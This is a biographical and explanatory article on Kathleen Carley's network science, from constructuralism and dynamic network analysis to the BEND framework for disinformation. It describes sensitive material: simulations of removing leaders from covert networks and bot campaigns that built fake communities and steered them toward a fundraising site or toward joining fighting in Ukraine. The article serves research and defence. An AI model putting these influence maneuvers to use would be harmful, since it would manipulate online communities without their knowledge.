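# Kathleen M. Carley: from Harvard sociology to network science and disinformation research at Carnegie Mellon

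## Education and early work at MIT, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon

Kathleen M. Carley, born in Pueblo, Colorado, in 1956, is a computational social scientist. She trained as a sociologist and has taught since 1984 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where she is now a professor in the School of Computer Science. She directs two research centers there. CASOS models organizations and networks by computer, and IDeaS studies online disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread deliberately.

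Carley, a sociologist, came to run a disinformation center because whether a false story reaches someone depends largely on whom that person hears from. Since the 1980s she has studied how people's contacts and knowledge shape each other. She first developed this theory for small groups and firms, long before social media existed. How much of it applies to social media is harder to say, and depends on what the early theory contained.

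### Networks and simulations

Carley uses two methods throughout her work. One is social network analysis, which treats a group as a set of nodes (the people) and ties (the relations between them, such as friendship or email). Once researchers have recorded who has a tie to whom, they can measure how well placed each person is. These measures are called centrality measures, and the simplest is the number of ties a person has.

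Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all talk to one another, Cleo also talks to Dev, and Dev talks to Eva. Cleo scores highest, with three ties. Ana and Dev score the same, with two each, even though news from Ana, Ben and Cleo reaches Eva only through Dev. Another centrality measure reflects this difference by counting how many of the shortest routes between other people pass through each person.

The second method is the agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individuals (agents) follow rules and group patterns emerge from their interactions. It lets a researcher try out a theory of behavior on a whole simulated society. But the simulation shows only what would happen if people followed the rules, so researchers need outside evidence to determine whether they do.

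### From Pueblo to Harvard

Carley traces her interest in the mathematics of groups to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, which feature "psychohistory", a science of large populations that scholars use to foresee the fall of a galactic empire. She told the local news site NEXTpittsburgh shortly before IDeaS opened that the series is "probably what inspired me to go to college". In a 2011 profile for Carnegie Mellon's magazine, Melissa Silmore describes Carley reading the novels by flashlight at age twelve. Nobody in Carley's family had finished college, and she heard at her Catholic school that girls should not waste their time on mathematics.

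The attachment has lasted. In 2024 Carley won the career award of the American Sociological Association's mathematical section, according to the section's newsletter, *Mathematical Sociologist* (2024). She titled her award lecture, scheduled for August 2025, "Digital Dreams: From Science Fiction to Computational Sociology". The abstract, in *Mathematical Sociologist* (2025), presents Asimov's dream as feasible now that researchers have network analysis, artificial intelligence and plentiful digital data. Her early theory was much less ambitious, offering a mechanism for how groups change but no forecast for any particular group.

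Carley earned two bachelor's degrees at MIT in 1978, in economics and political science. According to Silmore, she also signed up for every artificial intelligence course on offer, and a professor there warned her that she would never make it as a female mathematician. Alongside her studies, she worked as a research assistant in political science. Her vita lists jobs with Lincoln Bloomfield from June 1975, with Bloomfield and Hayward Alker jointly from February 1977, and with Alker alone in the summer of 1978, but does not give their topics. Both men studied international relations, and Alker was an early advocate of mathematical methods in that field, so the work may have been her first contact with formal models of politics.

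In September 1978 Carley moved to Harvard for a doctorate in sociology, which she finished in June 1984 with a thesis called *Consensus Construction*. She taught introductory statistics, and for four years she wrote software and managed computer systems for the sociologist James Davis. Harrison White (1930–2024), a physicist who had turned to sociology, taught her network analysis.

White's central idea was that social structure lies in the pattern of relations among people. Columbia University's *In Memoriam* (2024) contrasts this with the older habit of looking for it in individuals' traits and attitudes. His best-known tool is structural equivalence. Two people are structurally equivalent if they have the same ties to the same third parties, whether or not they are tied to each other. Degenne, Godart and Grossetti (2025), in *Harrison White, the Pioneer of Network Analysis*, illustrate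 it with a secondary school. An analyst with a record of who deals with whom, but no names or job titles, could still separate the teachers, who all deal with the same pupils, from the pupils, who all deal with the same teachers.

Real people never have exactly the same ties, so White and his students devised algorithms that group those with the most similar ties. The result, a blockmodel, replaces hundreds of individuals with a handful of positions and the relations between them. White also modeled how one job move sets off others. When someone leaves a post, the person who fills it leaves another one empty, which someone else then fills, and so on.

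Carley's theory keeps White's premise that structure consists of relations but departs from him in two ways. First, the ties in her theory shift with every conversation, whereas a blockmodel sorts ties that a researcher has already observed. Second, she treats each person's knowledge as the cause of that person's relations. White's mature theory, as Degenne and colleagues stress, avoided hypotheses about the mind. This comparison is an interpretation of their work, and Carley may describe White's influence differently.

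Her interest in cognition may have had another source at Harvard. Academic Tree, a user-edited database of academic lineages, lists Harrison White and the psychologist Sheldon White as co-chairs of her thesis, and John Padgett, one of the network researchers around Harrison White, as a committee member. Silmore mentions only Harrison White, and the vita gives the thesis title without a supervisor. One user-edited entry is weak evidence, so the joint supervision is plausible but unconfirmed.

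### Constructuralism

Carley called her theory constructuralism. It holds that people who have knowledge in common interact more, and that interaction spreads knowledge and changes social ties. Her first versions, from the mid-1980s, specified how a person stores knowledge, acquires it and shifts attention, but other researchers adopted a much simpler version.

In her 1991 *American Sociological Review* article *A Theory of Group Stability*, Carley asked why some groups last longer than others and absorb new members or ideas without losing what sets them apart. She opened with two fictional consulting companies, Fairview and Taliesin, both expert in designing medical information systems. Six men with business degrees from the same institute founded Fairview. Its members get on well, often meet on Monday evenings and tend to agree on how to develop a system. Taliesin has equal expertise but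 a different make-up. Carley used the comparison to ask how such differences in who knows what, and who talks to whom, affect a group over time.

In the model, each agent knows some facts but not others. *FilterBubbles_in_Carley1991*, a 2025 re-implementation in CoMSES Net's online model library, describes the steps. In each round, an agent picks a partner with a probability proportional to the number of facts they share. If the partner is already busy, they don't meet. Otherwise, each passes on one of its facts, chosen at random, and the other adopts it. Agents then choose their next partners based on their updated knowledge.

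To turn "proportional" into a probability, write S(i, j) for the number of facts that i and j both know, and divide by the total of i's overlaps:

P(i chooses j) = S(i, j) / [S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, n)]

The total can either include or exclude i's overlap with itself, which is the number of facts i knows. CoMSES Net's summary gives the proportions but no divisor. *The Changeability of Social Interaction* (Shen, 2013), a reworking of Carley's model, counts interaction with oneself, and so does the example here. One can think of it as time spent alone.

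In a group of three people, A knows facts 1, 2 and 3, B knows 2, 3 and 4, and C knows only 4. A shares three facts with herself, two with B and none with C, for a total of five. Her chances of interacting with each are therefore 3/5, 2/5 and 0, so she cannot meet C. When A and B talk, B passes on fact 4 and A passes on something B already knows. A's overlaps become four, three and one, for a total of eight, which gives her a 1/8 chance of interacting with C.

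| Who chooses | Chances of A, B, C before | Chances of A, B, C after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/5, 2/5, 0 | 1/2, 3/8, 1/8 |
| B | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 |
| C | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

A single conversation has created a tie between A and C, who previously had nothing in common, although C took no part in it. C, who knows only one fact, turns to A a third of the time, while A has more in common with B and turns to C only an eighth of the time. B's chance of choosing C has fallen from 1/6 to 1/7, even though neither of them has learned or forgotten anything, because B now has more in common with A. The chance of choosing someone depends on how much knowledge the two share relative to the alternatives. Dropping the self-overlap would raise A's chances of meeting B and C, but after the conversation she would still favor B over C by three to one.

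The outcome also depends on chance. B could have passed on fact 2 or 3, which A already had. In any one meeting between them, the probability is 2/9 that A learns something and B does not, as in the table, and 4/9 that neither learns anything.

If these three keep talking and nothing new arrives, everyone ends up knowing all four facts, and each is equally likely to choose any of the three. Carley was interested in groups that do not stay closed like this. She concluded that groups that are stable in the short run may not keep their distinctiveness in the long run, as new members enter or new ideas appear. The example suggests why. If A and B are the group and C is the outsider, the one fact B shared with C was enough to give A something in common with C too. Easy talk among members holds a group together, but it also spreads outside knowledge quickly to every member. A firm like Fairview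 could therefore seem very stable and still lose its character after a few new hires.

Shen accepts that the model accounts for the familiar findings that similar people associate with one another and that ties differ in strength, but objects to how little the agents do. In the model, a shared fact always brings people closer. Shen gives the counterexample of two friends at work, one of whom is promoted. Both now know that one is the other's boss, and this shared knowledge may well keep them apart. Shen adds that people choose which facts to act on, so the two friends might be formal in the office and friendly after hours. Shen also argues that people create new common ground, as when members of an immigrant community come to treat one another as family.

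These are fair criticisms of a theory that explains behavior by knowledge alone. But partners and facts are chosen at random, so two societies with identical starting points can have different histories. The re-implementation on CoMSES Net runs the same simulation a hundred times for this reason. The further criticism that the approach makes behavior completely predictable from external conditions is therefore overstated.

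The 1991 model also omits things that matter more for Carley's later work. Its facts all have equal weight and are neither true nor false, and its agents accept whatever they hear, so no agent can lie, doubt a claim or trust one speaker over another. The model can show how a rumor would spread through a group and which new contacts would follow, but it can't explain why people believe the rumor.

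Carley's group later built the theory into a program called Construct, which narrowed some of the gaps. Carnegie Mellon University describes one version, Construct-TM, as having interaction based on relative similarity at its core, with beliefs added later so that agents make decisions based on how they think the world looks. Dipple, Kowalchuck and colleagues were still documenting the program in *Construct User Guide* (2021), thirty years after the article, with support from the Knight Foundation and the US Office of Naval Research. People outside the group have also kept using the basic version. The CoMSES Net model adds a "filter bubble", a cap on how many others an agent may choose from, which makes a theory about office conversation a little closer to how a social media feed works.

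### Allen Newell and the move into computer science

Carley arrived at Carnegie Mellon partly by chance. Silmore reports that Carley and her husband Rick, an electrical engineer, were visiting a relative at the university soon after finishing their doctorates and dropped in on the departments in their fields. The departments invited both of them back to discuss faculty posts. She chose Carnegie Mellon for the chance to work with Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence who also built computer models of human thought.

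Carley and Allen Newell's paper *The Nature of the Social Agent* appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology* in 1994, two years after Newell's death. It uses two dimensions to describe what an artificial agent needs in order to count as social. The first is the agent's capacity to process information, which ranges from omniscience to limited attention and memory, and eventually to having emotions as well. The second is the kind of situation the agent has knowledge of, which ranges from a task with nobody else in it to a setting with other agents, social positions, group goals and a cultural history.

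Carley and Newell argued that social behavior requires both an agent with limited abilities and a rich social environment. An agent that already knew everything would have no reason to ask a colleague for advice or follow a custom. But a limited agent working alone on a task is not social either, since it has no one to learn from and no roles or norms to consider.

By this standard, the agents in the 1991 model are only partly social. They have limited knowledge, as the standard requires, and can learn from one another, but they have no feelings, positions or goals. The paper offered a way to check what any such simulation leaves out, but it did not supply the missing parts. A model that included them all would be far harder to run and understand than one whose results can be checked by hand for three people.

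Carley's job titles also shifted toward computing. She began in September 1984 as assistant professor of sociology and information systems, and became associate professor of sociology and organizations in 1990. In 1998, the year she became director of CASOS, she became full professor of sociology, organizations and information technology. Since 2002 she has been professor of computation, organization and society, and her main appointment has been in the School of Computer Science, with courtesy appointments in business, public policy and the social sciences. Her department there, then called the Institute for Software Research International, dropped "International" from its name in late 2007 and became Software and Societal Systems in September 2022.

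## CASOS and the analysis of changing networks

CASOS, the Center for Computational Analysis of Social and Organizational Systems, grew out of Carley's research on how organizations adapt. According to her vita, she became its director in September 1998. From March 1999 to August 2000, the vita also lists her as leading CASOS as a research "thrust", and then as a laboratory, within Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Complex Engineered Systems, so the center may have taken a while to become independent. She taught a CASOS summer course on networks and simulation in 1999 and was still teaching a version of it in 2024.

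The National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research paid for the early work. One Navy grant, whose number dates from 1997, supported research on "adaptive architecture". In her talks at the time, Carley used the term to mean the structure of a military command and how a staff might reorganize when its situation changes.

From September 2001 she also asked whether models of what helps an organization adapt could show how to stop a hostile one from adapting. In February 2002 she lectured at Penn State on designing adaptive teams and gave a talk to network researchers in New Orleans titled "Stopping Adaptation and Encouraging Destabilization".

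In *Linking Capabilities to Needs*, Carley attributes the new demand for network analysis to terrorism. Policymakers, the military and the intelligence agencies wanted to know which techniques could help defeat it, and press coverage of "linking the dots" had drawn public attention to the field. The National Research Council held a workshop on November 7–9, 2002, to find out how well the field's methods matched these needs. According to the council's *Workshop Agenda*, a representative of the Office of Naval Research helped open the meeting. Harrison White, Carley's teacher at Harvard, spoke on the first day about entrepreneurs in networks of markets. Carley presented dynamic network analysis later that day and gave the closing summary on the last day.

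By 2007, the Department of Defense and the CIA had joined the two original funders, according to the acknowledgments in *Toward an interoperable dynamic network analysis toolkit* (Carley, Diesner and colleagues, 2007).

### Dynamic network analysis

Most social network analysis before 2002 dealt with small groups that had clear boundaries. Researchers typically recorded two or three kinds of tie, such as friendship and advice, among one kind of node at one point in time, with nearly complete information. In *Dynamic Network Analysis*, Carley points out that a terrorist group meets none of these conditions. Its members use aliases, and reports about them may be old, wrong or deliberately misleading. The group also changes, so an analyst who correctly identifies its central figure today may learn little about how it will work once that person is gone.

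Her alternative starts with the meta-matrix, a table of linked networks that she developed from an earlier scheme with the organizational researcher David Krackhardt. It has four kinds of node: people, knowledge or resources, events or tasks, and organizations. Nodes can have ties to others of the same kind or of a different kind, which gives four networks within kinds and six between them, ten in all.

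| | People | Knowledge or resources | Events or tasks | Organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | Who deals with whom | Who knows or has what | Who attends or does what | Who belongs where |
| **Knowledge or resources** | | How pieces of information connect | What each task needs | What each organization is capable of |
| **Events or tasks** | | | What comes before what | Which organizations support or attack what |
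| **Organizations** | | | | How organizations connect |

A change in one of these networks affects the others, and an analyst can use one to fill gaps in another. Suppose K(i, f) is 1 if person i knows fact f, and 0 if not. The overlap from constructuralism, the number of facts that i and j share, is then

S(i, j) = K(i, 1)K(j, 1) + K(i, 2)K(j, 2) + …

If events replace facts, the sum is the number of events that both people attended. Someone who cannot observe conversations can use these numbers to guess who knows whom.

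In the talk *Dynamic Network Analysis in Counterterrorism Research*, Carley (2007) gave two examples of how much this can change an analysis. Public sources on the political elite of one Middle Eastern country showed scattered, unconnected groups. When her team added data on who had access to which knowledge and resources, the elite became one connected network with two rival cores, one more reformist than the other. The extra ties rest on the assumption that people in that society who share a resource have probably met.

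The other example was the insurgency in Iraq, where two teams had gathered data without talking to each other. One team recorded who took part in each attack, and its data suggested many separate groups copying one another's methods. The second team recorded who attended resistance meetings, and its data suggested a central core that might be giving orders. Many of the same people appeared in both sets, and the combined data placed the small attack groups at the edge of the core, which the attack data alone had not shown.

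Carley also treats each tie as a probability. It depends on how sure the observer is that the tie exists and on how likely the tie is to be active at the time. New evidence can then raise or lower it, for instance by Bayes' rule. Say an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that two people are in contact. Both turn up at a small meeting, which would happen 60% of the time if they were in contact and 10% of the time if they were not. The chance of contact rises to

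(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

A second such meeting would raise it to 0.9, provided that the two meetings are independent pieces of evidence. (The figures are invented.)

The remaining change is that the people in the network learn and act. Carley models them as agents who seek out those similar to themselves, as in constructuralism, but who also go to experts when they need to know something and talk to those who share their tasks. They learn from these interactions, and the networks change as they learn. People can also join, die, go to prison or be promoted, and when someone leaves, all of that person's ties are removed. Carley compares the approach to quantum mechanics, with its probabilistic relations, except that her "atoms" can learn. The model itself uses no quantum formulas.

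### Cognitive load

The meta-matrix lets researchers measure a person's importance by more than contacts. Carley's main example is cognitive load, which she defines as the effort a person must make to hold their role in the group. It includes the people, resources and tasks the person must manage and the communication this requires. Belonging to an organization or attending an event adds to the load, because the person must coordinate with others there, learn from past events and train for coming ones.

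Someone with many friends and no duties would score high on the simplest centrality measure and fairly low on cognitive load. An organizer who deals with only a few people but runs several operations could have the opposite scores. Carley reports that in earlier work with Yuqing Ren, cognitive load helped predict who would emerge as a leader, with or without a leader's title. The chapter lists the measure's components but not their weights, so readers cannot calculate a score from it.

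### Removing people from simulated networks

Carley tested these ideas with DyNet, a simulation program that she hoped would become a flight simulator for analysts. In 2002 it was still an early version with no graphics. A user could enter a real network, or only its size and density, and let the agents interact, learn and forget. The user could then isolate some agents and see how the group's performance changed.

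She compared three ways of choosing whom to isolate: at random, by number of ties, and by cognitive load. In one set of runs the target was a random network, where every possible tie is equally likely. In another it was a cellular network, which she designed to fit the available information about covert groups. Each cell had three to ten members, all tied to one another.

The best way to choose targets depended on the structure of the network. Hierarchies, random networks and cellular networks also differed in how they changed over time and how well they spread information and performed the same task. The cellular networks recovered from all three kinds of attack, and they found new leaders and regained performance faster than other structures.

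Part of this resilience comes directly from the design. A cell of ten has 45 internal ties, and if it loses one member, the other nine keep 36 ties and are all still directly connected. Links between cells are more fragile, and their recovery depends on the agents finding new contacts. When Carley isolated someone who connected separate groups, the agents usually found other contacts that rejoined them. Some recovery was bound to occur because the agents seek new partners by rule. The more informative finding is that the extent of recovery varied with the network's structure, the agents' basis for interaction, and how many people she removed and how often.

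In one run she isolated the person with the highest cognitive load, who was the group's emergent leader. Several new leaders took over, and each became more directive than the original. Carley likens this to cutting off a head of the Hydra. A government that killed or arrested a leader could end up facing more leaders than before.

Still, any removal in the simulations lowered performance more than doing nothing, and losing an emergent leader hurt cellular networks especially badly in the short run. A temporary drop in performance might be enough to stop an attack planned for next week, but it would do much less to break up the group for good.

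Carley then tested attacks based on incomplete information. In one experiment the attacker knew of 100%, 90%, 75% or 50% of the group's members. Averaged over the three ways of choosing targets, attacks did more damage when the attacker had complete or nearly complete information, but even poorly informed attacks did some damage.

When she instead hid part of what the members knew, attackers with less information did more damage. Carley offers two explanations. An attacker with a poor view of the group's knowledge may overrate people who have fewer ties but a high cognitive load, whose loss hurts a cellular network most. The attacker's choices also become more varied, which makes it harder for the group to learn how to recover. Both explanations are plausible, but the chapter reports no run that separates them, and the result is not enough to conclude that attackers should generally gather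 less information.

### When the data are wrong

These experiments are limited because a researcher can compare what the attacker sees with the true network only in a simulation. Nobody outside a real covert group has its true network, so an analyst can't know whether 10% or 50% of it is missing.

Four years after the workshop, Carley gave her own answer with Borgatti and Krackhardt in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (2006). They generated random networks of many sizes and densities, then deleted ties, added false ties, deleted people or added people who did not exist, introducing one kind of error at a time in varying amounts. They checked how closely centrality scores from the altered data matched the true scores.

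Accuracy fell smoothly as errors increased, and the pattern was similar across centrality measures. Scores were most accurate in dense networks for every kind of error except missing ties, for which they were more accurate in sparse networks. Because the decline was regular, Borgatti and colleagues suggested that researchers could eventually attach confidence intervals to centrality scores.

In the talk published in 2007, Carley said that with errors of 10% or 20%, an analyst has little basis for naming the single most central person, but will be right about 80–90% of the time when saying only that a person belongs in the top 10%. She also conceded that the measures in her own software did not yet come with confidence intervals.

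The 2006 result applies to random networks with random errors, but a covert group's network is probably not random, and neither are the errors in data about it. Its important members have the most reason to hide, so they may be the ones missing from the data. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eva, Cleo lies on the shortest route between four pairs of other people, and Dev on the route between three. If the observer never learns that Dev exists, Eva appears to have no contacts, and Ana, Ben and Cleo appear to have two ties each, so the observer can't tell that Cleo also helped hold the group together.

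Work outside Carley's group supports this concern. In *The effects of observation errors on the attack vulnerability of complex networks*, Booker (2012) ran simulations at the MITRE Corporation in which an attacker picked targets from a faulty copy of a network and removed them from the true one. Booker generated 1,000 pairs of true and faulty networks for each combination of conditions and measured damage by how much the largest connected group shrank. With enough false or missing ties, targeted attacks did no better than removing people at random. Missing people weakened targeted attacks the most, since an attacker cannot remove someone who is not in the data. When enough people were missing, targeted attacks did worse than random ones.

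Booker's networks stayed fixed after each attack, while Carley's agents could form new ties. But in both sets of simulations, attacks were less effective when the attacker did not know who belonged to the group.

### The software and its use on real groups

CASOS built programs to do this kind of analysis on real data. AutoMap extracts networks of people, ideas, resources and events from texts such as news reports. ORA measures and draws these networks to identify key people, subgroups and weak points, and DyNet can simulate what might happen next. CASOS linked the programs partly for speed. Carley recalls that after arrests had foiled a bomb plot by the militant group Jemaah Islamiyah, analysts asked her team what would happen to the group next. They wanted the answer "yesterday", though such a question usually took months to answer.

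Carley and colleagues demonstrated the set of programs on 368 texts about a covert network in the Middle East. They wanted software that could handle a million nodes, whereas traditional tools had been designed for fewer than a thousand. They cautioned that their findings about the network were illustrative and left validation for later.

Carley's team used public sources to map al Qaeda's network for each year from 2000 to 2003. In 2000, everyone in the network was connected except for some isolated individuals. By 2003 it had split into two cores, linked only by members having been in the same places. Communication routes had grown longer on average, but the remaining contacts better matched members' tasks. Carley took this as a sign of a leaner and more tightly organized group.

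The team also simulated several interventions on the 2000 network. Removing bin Laden lowered performance, and removing the 25 people with the highest cognitive load, which Carley by then called cognitive demand, lowered it more. Carley said the measures of performance in use were how short the communication routes were and how accurately a group with that structure would perform a simple classification task. Neither measures the ability to carry out an attack. She said the results were useful for ranking options but did not predict the size of any effect.

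One result needs more caution than Carley gave it. The simulation listed pairs of people who might start to interact if bin Laden were gone, and she described the top pair as having a probability of almost exactly one. The table she showed gives that pair a raw value of about 0.074 and a "normalized" value of 1. In the other rows, the normalized value is the raw value divided by 0.074, so the 1 means only that this pair ranked first, not that the two were nearly certain to interact. Her practical advice, to check whether they were already in touch, is sensible either way.

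An audience member asked how anyone could test such a model, given that even observational studies of vitamins have misjudged cause and effect. Carley replied that her team had tested it on groups at NASA and at three companies she could not name. She said it scored 0.8 to 0.9 at predicting changes in who interacted with whom, but was worse at predicting who would stop interacting. She said it had also correctly predicted who would lead Hamas after Ahmed Yassin. The workplace tests are better evidence than the Hamas prediction, which was a single case in a group with only a few likely successors. However, Carley didn't explain the score in the talk or compare it with that of a simple guess.

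Two other CASOS programs simulate whole populations. Construct, which grew out of constructuralism, models how information campaigns change beliefs and behavior. BioWar models the spread of disease through a city from an ordinary epidemic, a chemical spill or a biological attack. The center's *Related Faculty* page lists uses of its research beyond terrorism, including tax outreach, airline rerouting and health. ORA later gained features for social media data.

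### Honors

Carley has received awards from sociologists, network researchers and engineers. In 2001 the American Sociological Association's section on sociology and computers, which she had led in the mid-1990s, gave her its lifetime achievement award. The International Network for Social Network Analysis gave her its Simmel Award in 2011, when she also delivered a keynote at its conference, and its Richards Award in 2021. The Richards Award recognizes exceptional contributions to network science tools and is the most directly connected of her honors to software such as ORA. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers made her a fellow in 2013.

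In 2014 Carley received the Allen Newell Award for Research Excellence, named after the colleague who had drawn her to Carnegie Mellon. According to her vita, the award recognized methods for establishing how human communication affects software quality. This fits a series of papers she wrote with James Herbsleb, Marcelo Cataldo and others on how programmers coordinate, two of which had won awards in 2006 and 2008. Those papers compare the communication that a team's work requires with the communication that takes place, much as Carley's team did for al Qaeda.

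The University of Zurich's Faculty of Business, Economics and Informatics awarded her an honorary doctorate in April 2019 and held a symposium on computational social science in her honor, where she gave a keynote called "Social Cybersecurity Dynamics".

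## The turn to disinformation and the founding of IDeaS

Two months after the Zurich symposium, Carley gave a talk with almost the same title by teleconference to a US defense and homeland security audience. The host was Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a Defense Department program that connects military planners with researchers. Her speaker biography in SMA's *Social Cyber-Security Dynamics* (2019) lists social media studies of Benghazi, Darfur and the Arab Spring alongside her older work on terrorism and tax outreach. The social media studies came between her work on covert networks in the 2000s and her disinformation research.

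### From crises to influence campaigns

Carley's vita shows a gradual change in her work on social media. In 2009 she and Terrill Frantz wrote a guide to collecting a Facebook user's contacts for analysis in ORA. She gave three talks on the Arab Spring in 2012, and from 2014 to 2016 she worked on using Twitter for tsunami warnings in Padang, Indonesia. In these projects, social media was mainly a source of information about offline events. In August 2015 she taught a tutorial on detecting bots (accounts run wholly or partly by software), and by July 2017 she was lecturing in Cologne on "Bots and Fake News".

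The clearest link between the two subjects is a study of ISIS supporters on Twitter that her doctoral student Matthew Benigni published with her and Kenneth Joseph in 2017. Carley (2020), in *Social cybersecurity*, retells one episode from it, in which someone used bots to manipulate those supporters. Syrian expatriates and ISIS sympathizers were listening to a prominent imam online. The bots, many copies of one called the "Firibi gnome", mentioned one another until they looked like a community with a common interest. They then followed and retweeted the imam, who may not have known about it, and the platform began to give their posts priority among his followers. Finally, the bots recommended a website that was collecting money for the children of Syria.

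Government interest grew at about the same time. On October 25, 2017, according to her vita, Carley briefed the National Security Council, which advises the president, on "Present and Future Influences of Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Warfare". She took part in a council working group two days later. The vita doesn't record what she said at either meeting, but that month she also spoke to NATO about influence operations and to a military audience about disinformation campaigns.

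From 2017 to 2019 she also sat on a National Academies committee that surveyed what the social sciences could offer intelligence analysts over the next decade. Its 2019 report included social cybersecurity as a field of research, and Carley presented that part at the launch in September.

She had already made the case to the Army with David Beskow, one of its lieutenant colonels, who was writing his doctorate with her. In *Social Cybersecurity*, published in *Military Review*, Beskow and Carley (2019) argued that two changes had made societies easier to manipulate. Outsiders no longer had to be physically near a society to influence it, and governments and large news organizations no longer controlled most of the flow of information. Beskow and Carley wanted the military to teach its members about the threat and give its units clearer authority to use the platforms' data interfaces.

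In the article, Beskow and Carley compare Russia's "information blitzkrieg" with the German blitzkrieg of the Second World War and warn of strategic effects on the same scale. They rely on examples and quotations from generals, and do not measure how far any campaign changed people's views or behavior.

### Motives and funders

Carley says she does this work partly out of an interest in large populations, which she traces to Asimov, and partly because she wants people to be able to talk to one another online without undue influence.

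Beskow and Carley acknowledge three awards from the Office of Naval Research, with numbers that date from 2013, 2016 and 2018. The first two came under Minerva, a Defense Department program for social science. In her 2020 paper, Carley writes that the research behind her framework for influence campaigns began in late December 2013. Both the funding and the research therefore began before the alarm over fake news that followed the 2016 US election, and the Navy had been paying for her network research since the 1990s.

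None of this contradicts her own account, but an early love of Asimov better explains her career modeling groups than her move into disinformation in the mid-2010s. The ISIS research and the Navy's support are more direct evidence of why she made that move.

### Social cybersecurity

Carley's 2020 paper defines social cybersecurity as an applied computational social science. The field aims to understand and forecast how digital media change behavior, politics and culture, and to build what a society needs online to keep its essential character when others try to manipulate it.

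She credits this definition to the National Academies, but Beskow and Carley quote nearly the same words from a 2018 conference paper that Carley wrote with Guido Cervone and others. Carley also sat on the committee that produced the survey, so the survey gave the definition official standing but was not an independent endorsement.

Social cybersecurity protects people and the groups they belong to, while ordinary cybersecurity protects computers and databases. Breaking into a newspaper's server to rewrite an article is an attack on a machine, but someone could also run a thousand fake accounts to make the article's few critics look like a majority, possibly without breaking into anything. Carley also distinguishes her field from cognitive security, which studies how messages exploit the limits of an individual's mind. She studies people in a social setting, where an attacker can change the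 community as well as the message.

Carley's team counted 1,437 papers in the field up to 2019, drawing on 43 disciplines. Disinformation was the largest topic. She excluded research on privacy, which she treated as a separate field. She found that most researchers did not know of others outside their own group, sometimes even at their own university.

### The BEND framework

BEND is the scheme Carley and her colleagues use to describe influence campaigns. It has sixteen tactics, called maneuvers. Eight act on content (what people are talking about) and eight act on ties (who is talking to whom). The name comes from the tactics' first letters.

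| | Tactics that act on content | Tactics that act on ties |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Engage: bring in a related topic | Back: make an opinion leader more important, or create one |
| Positive | Explain: add detail | Build: create a group, or the appearance of one |
| Positive | Excite: arouse joy or enthusiasm | Bridge: connect two or more groups |
| Positive | Enhance: keep the group on its topic | Boost: make a group larger, or seem so |
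| Negative | Dismiss: argue that the topic is unimportant | Neutralize: make an opinion leader less important |
| Negative | Distort: change the main message | Nuke: break a group up, or seem to |
| Negative | Dismay: arouse sadness, worry or anger | Narrow: cut a group off from others |
| Negative | Distract: switch to something irrelevant | Neglect: make a group smaller, or seem so |

Ben Nimmo, an analyst of Russian propaganda, described the four negative content tactics in 2015, before BEND existed. Carley thought his list was too narrow because it covered only messages, and only destructive ones. In BEND, a "positive" tactic builds up a topic or group, but it can still serve a harmful campaign.

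To apply the framework, an analyst first identifies the accounts involved and their types, such as bots, news agencies or celebrities. Software then checks which of the sixteen tactics each message is consistent with. Finally, the analyst looks at how the target's contacts and conversation have changed over time. Carley's early evidence suggested that excite, enhance, dismay and distort were the most common tactics for spreading disinformation. She reports that her team tested the measures on Twitter data and used them in military exercises, elections and disasters, but she gives no error rates in the 2020 paper.

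### A campaign in Ukraine

One of Carley's examples comes from the conflict in Ukraine. Young men who did not know one another were posting provocative pictures of women on Twitter. Bots began to post similar pictures and to mention several of the men in the same tweet, so that each man learned of others with the same interest. The men started to follow one another and became a group. The bots then occasionally tweeted where to get guns and ammunition and how to join the fighting. Beskow and Carley describe the material the bots added as anti-Ukrainian and pro-Russian.

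Carley identifies four tactics: mentioning the men together ("build"), rebroadcasting their pictures ("enhance"), using enthusiastic language ("excite"), and sending the later messages about the conflict ("distort"). Only "build" acts on ties between people, but without it the "distort" messages would have had no audience.

A hypothetical example shows what network analysis can add. Suppose one bot mentions five men who are strangers to one another. At first the bot is their only connection, so it lies on the shortest route between all ten pairs of men, and deleting it would make them strangers again. Once all five follow one another, they have ten direct ties, so the bot lies on none of the shortest routes and deleting it would leave the group intact. An analyst who saw only the final network could easily miss the account that created it.

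The campaign also fits constructuralism, although the 2020 paper does not cite Carley's 1991 article. The men had something in common, which in her early theory makes contact more likely, but they had no way of finding one another until the bots connected them. The theory would not explain why a man who shared pictures of women might then take up arms. The paper does not report how many did, or how many men and bots were involved, and refers readers to a 2019 chapter by Benigni and colleagues for details.

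### What rests on network analysis

All eight tactics on the right of the table are changes in a network, and Carley's main unit of study, the topic-oriented community, is also partly a network. It is a set of accounts that interact with one another and discuss the same subject. An analyst needs one network of accounts and another linking accounts to topics, much as the meta-matrix links people to knowledge. Carley calls the community an echo chamber when its ties become extremely dense and its topic very narrow, though she gives no cutoff for either condition in the paper.

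Network measures also identify influential accounts. A super-spreader reaches many others, for example through a large following. A super-friend has many mutual ties. The imam in the Syrian case was a super-spreader, which made him useful to the bots whether or not he was part of the plan.

To study the content tactics, Carley's group uses a text program called NetMapper to estimate a writer's emotional state and attitude toward a particular subject. She found that as much as half the time, the attitude toward a word of interest was the opposite of the message's overall tone. For example, a tweet that angrily condemns someone for calling the United States evil is friendly to the United States, but a program that measured only tone would misread it as hostile.

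The categories can be hard to apply consistently. In the Syrian case, Carley writes that the bots "boosted" the imam's influence, but in her table "back" means making an opinion leader more important, while "boost" means enlarging a group. In Ukraine, tweets about guns sent to a group that shared pictures of women could count as "distract" as easily as "distort". So other analysts may well label the same campaign differently, and the paper reports no test of how often they agree.

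### The problem of intent

Disinformation is deliberate by definition, but analysts see only posts and network ties. Carley acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a sender meant to deceive or was mistaken. She adds that many campaigns rely on innuendo, bad logic or facts taken out of context, so fact-checking would not expose them. In her view, many stories that people label disinformation are just different interpretations of the facts.

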